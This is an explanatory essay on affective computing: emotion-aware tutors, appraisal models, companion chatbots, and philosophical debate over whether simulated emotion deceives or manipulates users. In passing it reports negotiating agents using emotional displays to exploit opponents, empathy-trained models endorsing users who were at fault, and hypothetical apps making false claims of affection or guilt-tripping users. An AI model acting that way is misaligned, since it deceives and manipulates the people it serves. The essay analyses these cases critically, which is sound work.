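# Affective computing and emotional simulation: how systems influence users' feelings, and what evidence should come first

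## What affective computing is and how simulated emotion can influence a user

Affective computing is the design of computer systems that detect, display, respond to or influence human emotion. Examples include a webcam program that sorts faces into happy and sad and a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" to someone whose dog has died. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the field in the 1990s, and psychologists and neuroscientists now work in it alongside engineers. Much of the current debate concerns emotional simulation, which is a system's display of emotion or care, whether or not the system feels anything.

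### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the general term for emotions, moods and related states. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the positive or negative side of subjective experience, with a direction and an intensity. An emotion is a short, fairly strong episode of affect about something, such as a pupil's anger at an equation. A mood is weaker, lasts longer and needs no object, so a pupil may arrive irritable without being angry at anything. *The field of Affective Computing* (Gratch, 2021) also counts as affect attitudes, warmth or coldness towards other people, and dispositions such as anxiousness that can persist for years.

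Engineers care about these distinctions because a program can do something about some of these states and very little about others. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutoring programs that respond to affect, concentrates on emotions and on blends of feeling and thinking, such as confusion and boredom. It considers lasting moods and traits beyond what these programs can handle for now.

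According to Gratch, an emotion includes an appraisal of the situation, bodily changes, outward expression, an urge to act, the subjective feeling, and attempts to regulate all this. A machine can produce the outward expression without the rest, as people can. Salah and El Ali point out in *Affective User Interfaces* that a smile can signal approval in someone who isn't happy, and that designers likewise separate expression from feeling when they build an interface that looks afraid because it flinches from touch.

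### Picard's programme

Picard sketched the research programme in a 1995 technical report and developed it in the book *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997). The book defines affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". It proposes that computers should recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them (the quotation marks are Picard's).

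Picard based part of her case on neurology. Antonio Damasio had a patient, "Elliot", with frontal-lobe damage from a brain tumour. Elliot's IQ was normal or better, yet he could get stuck endlessly weighing options when choosing a time for an appointment, and he repeated bad decisions instead of learning from them. Picard thought the AI systems of the day, like Elliot, had lots of knowledge but no sense of what matters. The rest of her case, which bears on simulated emotion, was about communication. People click again and again on a button that doesn't work, as if the computer might detect their rising frustration, though no computer did in 1997.

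Detecting and displaying emotion are the functions of affective computing that look most like engineering, but the field's definition has included influence from the start. Influence gives the other two functions a shared purpose. There would be little point in building a tutor that spots a pupil's frustration and looks sympathetic unless the pupil might then feel or do something different.

### The working loop

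Picard's example was a computer piano teacher that slows down and encourages a pupil who is frustrated and making mistakes. About a decade later, she and others built a similar tutor for other subjects. *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) describes a conversational tutor with an animated character. It might, for example, be teaching Newtonian physics to a pupil who has just got the same question wrong for the third time.

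AutoTutor infers a pupil's emotional state from the conversation, her gross body movements and her face. It labels some mixture of short answers, fidgeting and a tight mouth "frustrated" rather than "bored". This step, called emotion recognition, is unreliable enough that Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, treat faces only as noisy proxies. Their system, Aura, does a similar job for a language model by turning webcam frames into probabilities for seven expressions, such as anger and sadness, and mapping those onto four states a tutor can act on: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored.

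Next the program has to choose a response. AutoTutor applies rules. Aura does a calculation: it keeps a running belief $b(s)$, the probability that the user is in state $s$, and selects the action with the highest expected value,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of how well action $a$ works out for a user in state $s$. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the pupil is frustrated with probability 0.6, confused with 0.3 and engaged with 0.1. Sympathetic wording is worth 5 if she is frustrated, 1 if confused and nothing if engaged, which comes to 3.3. A worked example is worth 2, 6 and nothing, which comes to 3.0. Sympathy wins, narrowly, and a slightly different guess about her face would have reversed the choice.

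Schuchert and Holz chose to reward engagement, penalise frustration, confusion and boredom, and apply a small penalty to each intervention. Because long-term human data were scarce, they estimated how users move between states from 24,929 synthetic sessions that GPT-4o wrote. A developer could change the rewards to favour time spent in the app and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

The program then displays its response. AutoTutor's character says something encouraging with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. Aura has no face, so it responds through the style of its text, which can change between sentences in the middle of an answer. After responding, the program observes again. If the pupil's face relaxes, the lesson continues. Otherwise, the program tries something else, perhaps the worked example. Aura waits three seconds between switches so that its style doesn't change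 too rapidly.

An ordinary chatbot runs a looser version of this loop without a camera. Its signal is the user's typed message, and its only evidence of how the user took the last reply is the next message. Some systems fall between the two. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) tests, in simulated lessons, a tutor that receives a short written description of the pupil's facial movements along with her question.

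Two studies tested whether affective systems help people learn. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues gave 84 learners two half-hour sessions with either the affective AutoTutor or the plain one. The affective version helped learners with little prior knowledge in the second session, but did worse than the plain one for knowledgeable learners in the first. Schuchert and Holz found larger gains in self-reported understanding with Aura than with an unmodified Llama-3 model among 20 participants, but Aura also simplified, summarised and gave examples. Neither study separates the effect of the sympathetic display from that of the other differences between the systems.

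### Three ways to produce the display

The oldest way to simulate emotion is with a script. A designer writes a rule (if the learner is confused, attribute the confusion to the material) and a line to go with it, which in AutoTutor begins "Some of this material can be confusing". Any sympathy in the words comes from the person who wrote them. When the program infers that the learner is confused, it plays the line with a suitable facial expression.

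Appraisal models don't need a separate rule for every event. They are based on appraisal theory in psychology, which holds that an emotion arises when a person compares an event with their goals and beliefs, considering whether it was expected, who caused it and whether anything can be done. The same bad event can lead to fear or anger. On Gratch's account, fear arises when the event seems uncontrollable and anger when control seems high. Popescu, Broekens and Someren (2013) built a simple appraisal model for video games, called GAMYGDALA. The developer lists each character's goals and marks how game events affect them, and the engine returns an emotion. A tutor character could work the same way. If the developer gave it the goal that the pupil solves the problem and marked a wrong answer as a setback, the engine would return something like disappointment for the animation to show.

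*EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) models how emotions change from moment to moment. Its test case came from a filming session with actors, when a pigeon unexpectedly flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor looked surprised, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, then smiled and worried about it. EMA represents such a scene as a list of facts (umbrella raised, bird approaching, actor not injured), with probabilities for actions and values for outcomes. For instance, it gives striking the bird an 80% chance of stopping it. When the facts change, the program recalculates the appraisals and produces a new emotion.

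The newest of these models uses simple arithmetic. Hilpert and colleagues simulate an agent whose goal, worth 1, is to throw a six. Before it has a die, it is 5 units from its goal and its affect is −5. Once it can throw, the one-in-six chance of success adds 1/6, giving about −4.83. A six brings +1 and, in the all-or-nothing version of the task, any other number brings −5. Hilpert and colleagues intend the model as a theory of human affect, which they still have to compare with human data, but nobody would suppose that calculating a negative value causes pain.

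Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn emotional language from people. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Angry customers write differently from satisfied ones, so predicting text well requires learning emotional patterns. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, often using human judgements of its replies. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared two anonymous replies to the same emotional-support conversation, the majority decided which was better, and about 2,800 such pairs went into training. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that human raters preferred conversations that language-model judges had scored as more empathic, and preferred them more strongly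 as the gap in scores grew. If raters generally share this preference, training on their ratings will push a model towards empathic wording even if nobody writes sympathetic replies for it to copy.

Whether anything more goes on inside such a model is disputed. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April 2026, Anthropic researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" pattern became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. Artificially strengthening some of these patterns changed what the model did. Anthropic calls these functional emotions but says the findings don't show whether the model feels anything.

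Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even calling a model's emotions "functional" goes too far. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body for action. They see no comparable reorganisation in the model, only learned representations of emotion concepts that shift its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. All of this leaves open whether machines feel, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the answer, because a script, a subtraction and a prediction of likely text can each put a caring sentence on the screen without any feeling behind it.

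### Three routes from the display to the user

Simulated emotion can move people even though the computer feels nothing, and one explanation is that people respond socially to computers out of habit. Picard draws on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford, who took classic studies of how people treat each other and replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, a computer gave a person a short lesson and then asked how well it had done. People gave it kinder evaluations than they did when a different computer asked about it. The pattern in these studies held even for computer science students, who knew that computers have no emotions. If this politeness carries over to chatbots, users will rate a chatbot too generously when the chatbot itself asks for the rating.

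Emotional contagion may also explain how simulated emotion influences a user. People catch emotions from those around them, often without noticing. "Enthusiasm is contagious in learning", Picard wrote in the 1995 report, and the designers of AutoTutor gave contagion as their reason for putting emotional expressions on its face. Gratch cites an experiment on Facebook as evidence that emotional signals can spread through a social network, but he says contagion is a less prominent view among researchers than the idea that people read emotional displays as information. For example, if an opponent takes advantage of you and then looks guilty, you might infer that it was probably an accident, whereas a smile would suggest that they will probably do it again. A computer tutor that looks worried could therefore affect a pupil in two ways. She might become worried herself through contagion, or she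 might take the expression as a sign that the tutor wants her to succeed, even though the software may not want anything.

The remaining route is the sense of being understood, which Picard counts among the greatest psychological needs. She observes that someone who is terribly upset will not feel understood if the other person gleefully answers "I understand!", because the reply has to reflect the emotion. Text can do this without a face or voice, and this is probably the route that matters most for chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that tracked this sense as one sign of attachment. The trial measured it by whether people felt connected, felt understood, and felt that the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings.

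These routes can easily operate together, but they lead to different predictions. A notice that the program has no feelings should weaken any inference about what the program wants, but it might have very little effect on emotional contagion or on habitual politeness, which can persist even in people with computer science degrees.

### When the feeling is the goal, the means or a by-product

People sometimes use a system specifically to change how they feel. For example, someone who is lonely at midnight might open a companion system (a chatbot, app or robot for continuing emotional interaction) to feel less lonely. It makes sense to measure whether she does, and for how long.

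In other cases, a system influences feelings as a means to something else, such as learning. Picard's 1995 report has the teaching system try to maximise pleasure and interest and minimise distress, while her 1997 book warns that the tutor should not always just try to make the user happy, because the goal is learning. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that when a language-model tutor acknowledged a confused student's difficulty or offered encouragement, this had no detectable link with better understanding or less renewed confusion at the next turn. One turn is a very short time, though, and encouragement may still help students persist.

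Systems can also use emotion to sell something or to keep a user in an app longer. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents* describes companies tracking audiences' emotional responses to different versions of a commercial to find out which works best. Gratch reports that he and his colleagues built negotiating agents whose emotional displays helped to exploit an opponent who remained convinced that the deal was fair, and who would therefore have rated the agent well in a satisfaction survey.

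Systems can also evoke feelings that no developer intended. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examined language models after training for empathy and found that they more often endorsed people who were at fault in the situation they described. On the study's measure, endorsement rose by 0.06 to 0.25, while scores on a standard test of flattery mostly stayed within about 0.04 of the original model's. Of two publicly released empathy-trained models that the researchers had selected in advance, one showed the effect clearly and the other barely at all. The study measured the models' replies, not readers' reactions, but a user might plausibly feel vindicated by such a reply.

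By-products matter because most emotional use of AI happens on products that weren't built for it. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a census-representative sample of UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used AI designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have used AI for these purposes. The true national figure may be somewhat lower, because the participants had agreed to join a study of talking to AI. The 33% also includes both people who chatted once for company and people who regularly sought emotional support.

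General-purpose systems have also shown more relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning attempts to build a bond with the user through such things as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose by nearly a point a year.

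## Philosophical argument: does simulated emotion deceive users?

Philosophers were calling simulated emotion deceptive long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In its most general form, which Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, sets out in order to reject, the charge covers every system that displays emotion. It runs roughly like this:

1. By displaying an emotion, a system tells the user that it has the feeling.
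2. The system has no feelings.
3. So the user comes away with a false belief.
4. It is wrong to give people false beliefs of this kind.

A false claim deceives only someone who believes it, so the argument also depends on users believing that the displayed emotion is real. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, cite the philosopher Thomas Carson's point that a lie can fail, but an act counts as deception only if somebody ends up with a false belief. A chatbot could tell a sceptical user every day that it adores her without deceiving her.

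Most writers on robots assume that the machines feel nothing, which is a safe enough assumption for a toy robot dog. The question is more open for language models, as the dispute over Anthropic's "functional emotions" showed. In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) try to settle it by tying care to mortality. They argue that only something that can die can care, and that a chatbot processing the fact that a user is sad no more feels sadness than a simulated rainstorm gets wet. This view of the mind is contested. Even if it is correct, it doesn't establish what users believe, and the charge of deception depends just as much on that.

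### Sparrow's robot dogs

One of the earliest full versions of the argument that simulated emotion deceives users concerns AIBO, a Sony robot dog that could express six emotions by wagging its tail, changing its eyes or moving its body. Promotional copy promised "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". About 90,000 people had bought an AIBO by the time Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to the idea of giving such robots to lonely old people.

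Sparrow grants that robot pets may one day evoke every response that real pets do, but he questions what those responses are worth. A dog can share a walk with its owner because the dog experiences the walk too, and it can be glad to see her. A robot can do neither, so its owner can enjoy being loved only if she believes, at some level, that the robot loves her. Sparrow thinks people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls the duty weak because some self-deception does people good, but he thinks it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. He would call such an owner foolish rather than unethical, and he blames the designers and sellers who intend the delusion, or who can foresee it and go ahead.

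Sparrow imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a virtual-reality machine that convinces them they are skiing and going to dances. He thinks few people would find this permissible, even if the grandparents discovered the truth and chose to stay. The example is rather loaded, because the grandparents are wrong about almost everything in their lives, while the owner of an AIBO robot dog knows where she is and who came to see her last week. Sparrow does not object to a robot dog as entertainment, on a par with a television or a spinning top.

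The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is his claim about belief. He admits that owners know their pet is a robot, but concludes that if they sincerely say they love it as they would a dog, they must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. This claim is very hard to test because it treats the affection itself as evidence of delusion. People also cry over characters in films without believing, in any way that affects what they do, that someone has died. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno also rejects Sparrow's description of love for a robot as morally deplorable sentimentality.

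### Coeckelbergh's three complaints

Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, thinks the charge that emotional robots deceive users combines three separate complaints: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions aren't real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

He replies that robots can't intend anything, because intention requires consciousness. He adds that their designers mostly want communication to feel natural, and that even a deliberate illusion can be innocent, as in children's films about talking rabbits. He agrees that the emotion is "not real" if that means a machine produced it, but asks why this should matter to someone enjoying the exchange. If "not real" means that the emotion doesn't express an inner self, he answers that the inner self is a fairly recent Western idea that Buddhist and Confucian traditions do without.

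On whether robots pretend, Coeckelbergh draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to us. The same robot appears as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give the laboratory view priority. He adds that philosophers who tell a contented owner that her experience is an illusion are paternalistic.

This last reply is too sweeping, because a companion robot either can or can't call a doctor, however it appears to its user. Coeckelbergh proposes judging emotional displays by whether they are appropriate to the setting rather than authentic, but his practical advice is more cautious. He tells designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that provoke the three complaints. He also agrees with Robert and Linda Sparrow that using robots to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem, though he wouldn't call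 it deception by the robot.

### Does "I missed you" report a feeling?

Cowie disputes the assumption that displaying an emotion amounts to claiming to have it. He says people don't normally treat emotional signs as declarations about an inner state. They don't call a frightened person dishonest for "whistling in the dark" or mind that dolls and the *Mona Lisa* smile without feeling anything, and few worry about exactly what feeling lies behind an animal's behaviour. Fischer similarly argues in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* that much human emotional expression is conventional social practice. For example, a receptionist who says "Oh no, I'm sorry!" on hearing about a missed train isn't claiming to feel sorrow.

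This seems right about smiles, warm voices and much sympathetic wording. But if a companion app greets a returning user with "I missed you", that sentence can be false in a way a smile can't. It describes a feeling during the user's absence, and an ordinary chatbot does no computing on a conversation between messages, so it couldn't have missed her while she was away. That holds even if language models turn out to have feelings of some kind while they generate text. The user can also ask the app whether it means it, which she can't do with the *Mona Lisa*. If it answers that it thought about her all day, that answer is false on any ordinary understanding of the words.

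A false report of this kind doesn't always deceive. Shops send "We miss you!" emails to lapsed customers, who don't take them literally. So Andreas Matthias, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, goes too far in holding that a machine saying "I love you" necessarily deceives because it lacks the corresponding mental state. But chatbots don't yet have a settled convention like the one for shop emails, and an app that remembers the name of the user's sister and asks how the job interview went gives the user some reason to take "I missed you" literally.

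Whether an emotional display deceives also depends on the user, as Cowie's own example of the doll shows. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia, and Sharkey and Sharkey report that many come to believe the doll is a real baby, although the manufacturer made it as a children's toy. They try to feed it, and some will give up their own bed so that it can sleep. So Cowie is right that emotional displays aren't deceptive by nature, but a particular display may still deceive, because some users may believe words that others take as a pleasantry.

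### Taking one sign of care for the whole

Cowie has a narrower worry, about behaviour rather than feelings. He thinks people may not mind much if an emotional sign doesn't reflect an inner state, but they do object when it misleads them about how a system will behave, particularly if they act on the mistake. Emotional signs are prone to cause such mistakes through what he calls *pars pro toto* ("part for the whole") reasoning, in which the user sees some of the behaviour that goes with an emotion in people and infers the rest.

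Ruth, a hypothetical user, is 79 and lives alone. Her companion app asks every morning whether she slept well and has taken her tablets. When she mentions feeling dizzy, it answers "I worry about you". A neighbour who talked like that would come round if Ruth stopped answering the phone. Ruth assumes, without putting it into words, that the app would do something similar, and she tells her sister there is no need to ring every morning any more. Then she falls in the bathroom. The app sends its usual question, gets no reply, and sends it again the next day, because it cannot contact anyone else.

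It makes no difference here whether the app felt worried. Ruth would still have been left on the floor if the app had real feelings but couldn't make phone calls, and an alarm with no feelings would have been fine if it rang her sister. For the same reason, a notice saying "I am an AI and have no feelings" would have been useless. Ruth may have known that already. She needed to know, before she spoke to her sister, that the app couldn't call for help.

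People who show one sign of care usually show others, because the concern that makes a neighbour ask how you are also makes her visit. Software developers have to build each sign separately. The affective computing chapter drafted for the IEEE Global Initiative, an ethics programme of a professional body for engineers, includes a related warning that developers can compartmentalise synthetic emotions or remove them entirely, and that people who don't realise this may bond too closely with a system and trust it too much.

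Cowie says that users who reason like Ruth are in a sense deceiving themselves, but the inference is so typically human that designers can hardly deny responsibility for it. He expects the problem to be worst among people without full adult judgement, and suggests asking users or their representatives to look for likely misreadings during design.

Institutions can also mistake a robot's friendly manner for competence. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that this manner will persuade people to put robots in charge of children. In 2020 they questioned whether a robot could tell a child fetching scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster. Current models might well be able to, but a friendly voice is no evidence either way, so a nursery would have to test them.

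### Scheutz on one-sided bonds

Sharkey and Sharkey summarise a 2011 chapter by Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, on the bonds people form with machines that can't return them. Scheutz warned that a company could exploit users' trust in a robot to sell them things. Sharkey and Sharkey add evidence that such bonds are common. Toddlers in a day-care centre bonded with a robot over five months, and adults have become attached to bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners.

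People's attachment to robot vacuum cleaners complicates the argument that simulated emotion deceives users. These machines display no affection, and presumably very few owners think their vacuum cleaner loves them, so at least some attachment doesn't depend on a false belief about the machine's feelings. Exploiting that attachment could still be wrong as manipulation, which doesn't require a false belief either.

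Scheutz suggested that the law could require robots to keep reminding users that a robot is a machine without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and they think it could spoil the comfort that some people get from a therapeutic robot. Scheutz also suggested giving robots an emotional system or a sense of morality, which Sharkey and Sharkey consider unlikely in the near future.

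Scheutz's *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* addresses a further difficulty with giving machines real emotions. People expect humanlike agents to notice and express emotion, so complex agents that can't do this will inevitably harm them. This is a reason to build agents with affect, but agents with genuine affect could suffer, which is a reason not to. Simulated emotion might give people what they need without creating anything that suffers, but it resolves the dilemma only if it doesn't wrong people in some other way.

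The IEEE draft says there is no coherent sense in which engineered AI can be made to suffer, because engineers could always avoid it. But an outcome can be avoidable and still happen, as when a badly designed bridge collapses. Engineers also don't design a language model's internal states one by one.

### Danaher on behaviour and betrayal

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher denies that a display of feeling is deceptive merely because it comes from a robot. He distinguishes three things people call robotic deception. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment (external state deception). It can signal a capacity or feeling it lacks (superficial state deception), or conceal one it has (hidden state deception).

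Simulated affection would normally fall under superficial state deception, but Danaher thinks it usually isn't deception, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. His partner can't look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does. He thinks we should judge robots the same way, by whether their behaviour is consistent and complete. Painted-on eyes are poor evidence that a robot can see, but following you around the room and describing your clothes is much better evidence. His claim is only about evidence, and he takes no position on what minds are.

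Danaher would presumably tell the user whose app said "I missed you" to look at what else it does. That is sensible advice, and it might have saved Ruth, whose app did only a small part of what a caring neighbour does. But it is weaker as a defence of "I missed you". Behaviour is good evidence of feeling in people because feeling usually explains it. A language model learned to write affectionate sentences from those people wrote, which gives us a rival explanation, and a thousand more such sentences won't help us choose between the two. Danaher argues that it shouldn't matter whether a robot has a biological body or brain, but this objection concerns how the behaviour came about, whatever the machine is made of.

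Hidden state deception worries Danaher much more. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as if to give you privacy, while a concealed camera keeps recording. If a company sells the robot as a friend, and it has shared its owner's life for months, Danaher calls this betrayal, because friendship brings duties of loyalty that an ordinary market exchange does not. The chatbot equivalent would be an app that tells users "you can tell me anything" and passes what they say to advertisers.

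Danaher thinks that if we regard every friendship with a robot as fake, we can't easily explain what is special about the harm of a robot's hidden camera. But a woman who learns that her husband was an undercover officer sent to watch her has surely been betrayed, even if he never loved her. So we can accept Danaher's verdict on the hidden camera and still reject his view of simulated love.

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot can deceive someone if its behaviour leads them to think that it cares, even if nobody intended this, just as a moth's camouflage deceives birds. They are replying to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that deception requires intention and is wrong only when it serves the deceiver. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They accept that Paro, a furry robot seal for therapy with older people, can improve well-being even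 though it gives some people an illusion of sentience. Their harm criterion is easier to apply than Sparrow's view, but it gives up his idea that a pleasant delusion can be bad in itself.

### Can anyone opt in to deception?

The IEEE draft is fairly permissive, though a disclaimer presents it as the opinion of committee members and not IEEE's position. It allows an affective system to deceive someone for that person's benefit, but not for the system's own. The designer must give a justification, and an external authority must approve it. Another version of the recommendation gives a licensing body or regulatory agency as an example of such an authority. The user must also opt in and know the context in which the system may deceive her.

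The opt-in condition need not be self-defeating, even though a statement can't deceive someone who knows it to be false. People can agree in advance to a kind of deception without knowing when it will happen, as poker players do. Patients in a drug trial do something similar when they accept that their pill may be a placebo, and this works because each patient remains unsure which kind she has.

Consent to simulated affection can weaken over time. Suppose a user ticks a box saying that her companion app may express feelings it doesn't have. If she keeps this in mind, "I missed you" doesn't deceive her, and she can enjoy it as she would a magic trick. If the knowledge fades after three months of daily conversation, the app does deceive her, and it relies on consent she gave before she knew how convincing it would be. The app could ask for her consent again every month, but each request would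 remind her that the affection isn't real.

The draft's own examples of search and rescue, elder care and child care make the problem worse. A person trapped under rubble, a toddler and someone with advanced dementia are among the people least able to opt in. A relative could consent for them, but that isn't the same as opting in themselves. Someone in the early stages of dementia who agrees to have a robot seal later on comes closer to opting in.

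The condition about who benefits also doesn't cover the company that owns the chatbot, which profits from the user. When a lonely subscriber hears "I missed you", feels better and renews for a year, the deception has benefited both the subscriber and the company. An outside authority would have to decide how much commercial gain is acceptable, and the draft contains no guidance on that.

### The premises that evidence could settle

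Researchers can test what users believe, whether disclosure corrects those beliefs, and whether users rely on them. But surveying users won't establish whether machines feel or whether harmless deception is wrong.

Users' beliefs about a chatbot are hard to measure. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, cite research in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. The pupils may have half-believed something they would have denied if asked, or "understanding" may just have been a fair description of its replies. Asking them what they expected ChatGPT to do would help distinguish these explanations. For example, a pupil who thinks it would alert someone if she said she was in danger has a false belief that matters, even if she says it has no feelings.

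Bhat and Long say that people's informal theories of how a system works are hard to dislodge, and that fine print rarely corrects them. In *Feeling Machines*, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) say that transparency isn't enough, because even fully aware users can form deep attachments. This is a good reason not to rely on notices to prevent attachment. But it is also evidence against deception, because if these users really are fully aware, a false belief didn't cause their attachment. Studies of disclosure, including experiments on AI labels and trials that track beliefs about AI consciousness, therefore need to measure belief and attachment separately.

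Whether a user relied on the deception depends on what she would have done had she known the truth. Ruth relied on it, because she would otherwise have kept her sister's morning call. Another user might half-believe that her app is fond of her, learn that it isn't, shrug and carry on chatting. Sparrow would say that a designer who foresaw these attachments had wronged both women, whereas Sharkey and Sharkey would first need to see that the second had been harmed.

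## Philosophical argument: when does shaping feelings become manipulation?

A friend who sits with a widow after the funeral wants her to feel less alone. A good maths teacher tries to make a class excited about fractions, and road-safety campaigners show a wrecked car to frighten people who text while driving. All of them are trying to change how somebody feels, and hardly anyone objects. So if a tutoring or companion app wrongs its users when it influences their feelings, the wrong must lie in the method or the results, not in the influence itself. Deception is one wrongful method, but people can also play on someone's guilt while telling only the truth.

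### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and lets her weigh them. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, but she can still reason, which is why she gives her money to a robber with a gun. Manipulation interferes with her reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines it as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

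They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong in how one party influences another, and by their definition all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for her. A conman whose victim walks away has caused only process harm.

Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without removing any of them. A cafeteria might put the fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die, which seems to make patients more likely to agree to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), philosophers still disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some defend nudges on the grounds that framing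 is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to give one of the figures first. The entry counters with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

A hypothetical savings app shows how hard these lines are to draw. Nadia is saving for a deposit on a flat and has set herself a weekly budget of £150. The app has a cartoon otter that looks sad when she overspends. Suppose the app comes in three versions.

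In the opt-in version, a set-up screen explains that the otter's sadness is meant to make her think twice and that she can turn it off, but she leaves it on.

The secretly helpful version has no such screen. The company has found that the sad otter reduces spending most when it appears late in the evening to users whose messages suggest they are tired and low, so the app shows it only then. Nadia assumes the otter is decoration, and she spends £40 a month less.

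The loan version uses the same timing, but the otter cheers up when she taps "top up", which opens an expensive loan that earns the company a commission.

### Influence the user can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way people "aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in Klenk, 2021, *(Online) manipulation*). Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people make decisions, such as a bias or a low mood. That weakness explains why the influence works, but the influence is manipulative because it is hidden.

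This view captures the feeling of having been manipulated. Nadia might well feel that way if a journalist revealed how the company timed the otter, even though she had saved £480 over the year. On this view, the secretly helpful version and the loan version both manipulate her, but the opt-in version does not.

But the otter itself isn't hidden in any version, so the view needs a rule about how much else Nadia has to be able to see. Requiring the company to explain the psychology of sad faces would be too much. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows roughly why it is there. Nadia could probably guess that a sad otter has something to do with her spending, but she couldn't guess that it was timed to appear when she felt low.

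Guilt trips are the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, though she can see what he is doing. Defenders of the view reply that Janice could take his pressure into account like any other fact. They say he coerced her if she really couldn't resist it, and that otherwise she merely acted on bad reasons. But these two options seem too limited, because people often recognise a guilt trip, resent it and give in anyway. That kind of pressure falls short of coercion but is worse than persuasion. A chatbot that begs a lonely user not to log off is pressuring them just as openly.

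Klenk also objects that if influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, a salesman's trick isn't manipulation when the customer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert his customers were, and the natural policy would be to train customers rather than restrain salesmen. Klenk grants that defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence avoids this problem, but that definition doesn't help with Janice's case.

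### Feelings that fit and feelings that don't

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should be appropriate to the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator believes is its ideal setting. Noggle models this on lying, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true.

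It is hard to say when influencing emotions becomes manipulation, because feelings can improve judgement as well as distort it. In *Wired Emotions*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces that detect and alter feelings, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) point out that an emotion involves an evaluation of its object. Someone who fears a dog sees it as dangerous, and the fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous but not if it is harmless. Moods have no object, so it is less clear what would make one fitting, and a system that only brightened or darkened a user's mood would be harder to judge by this standard.

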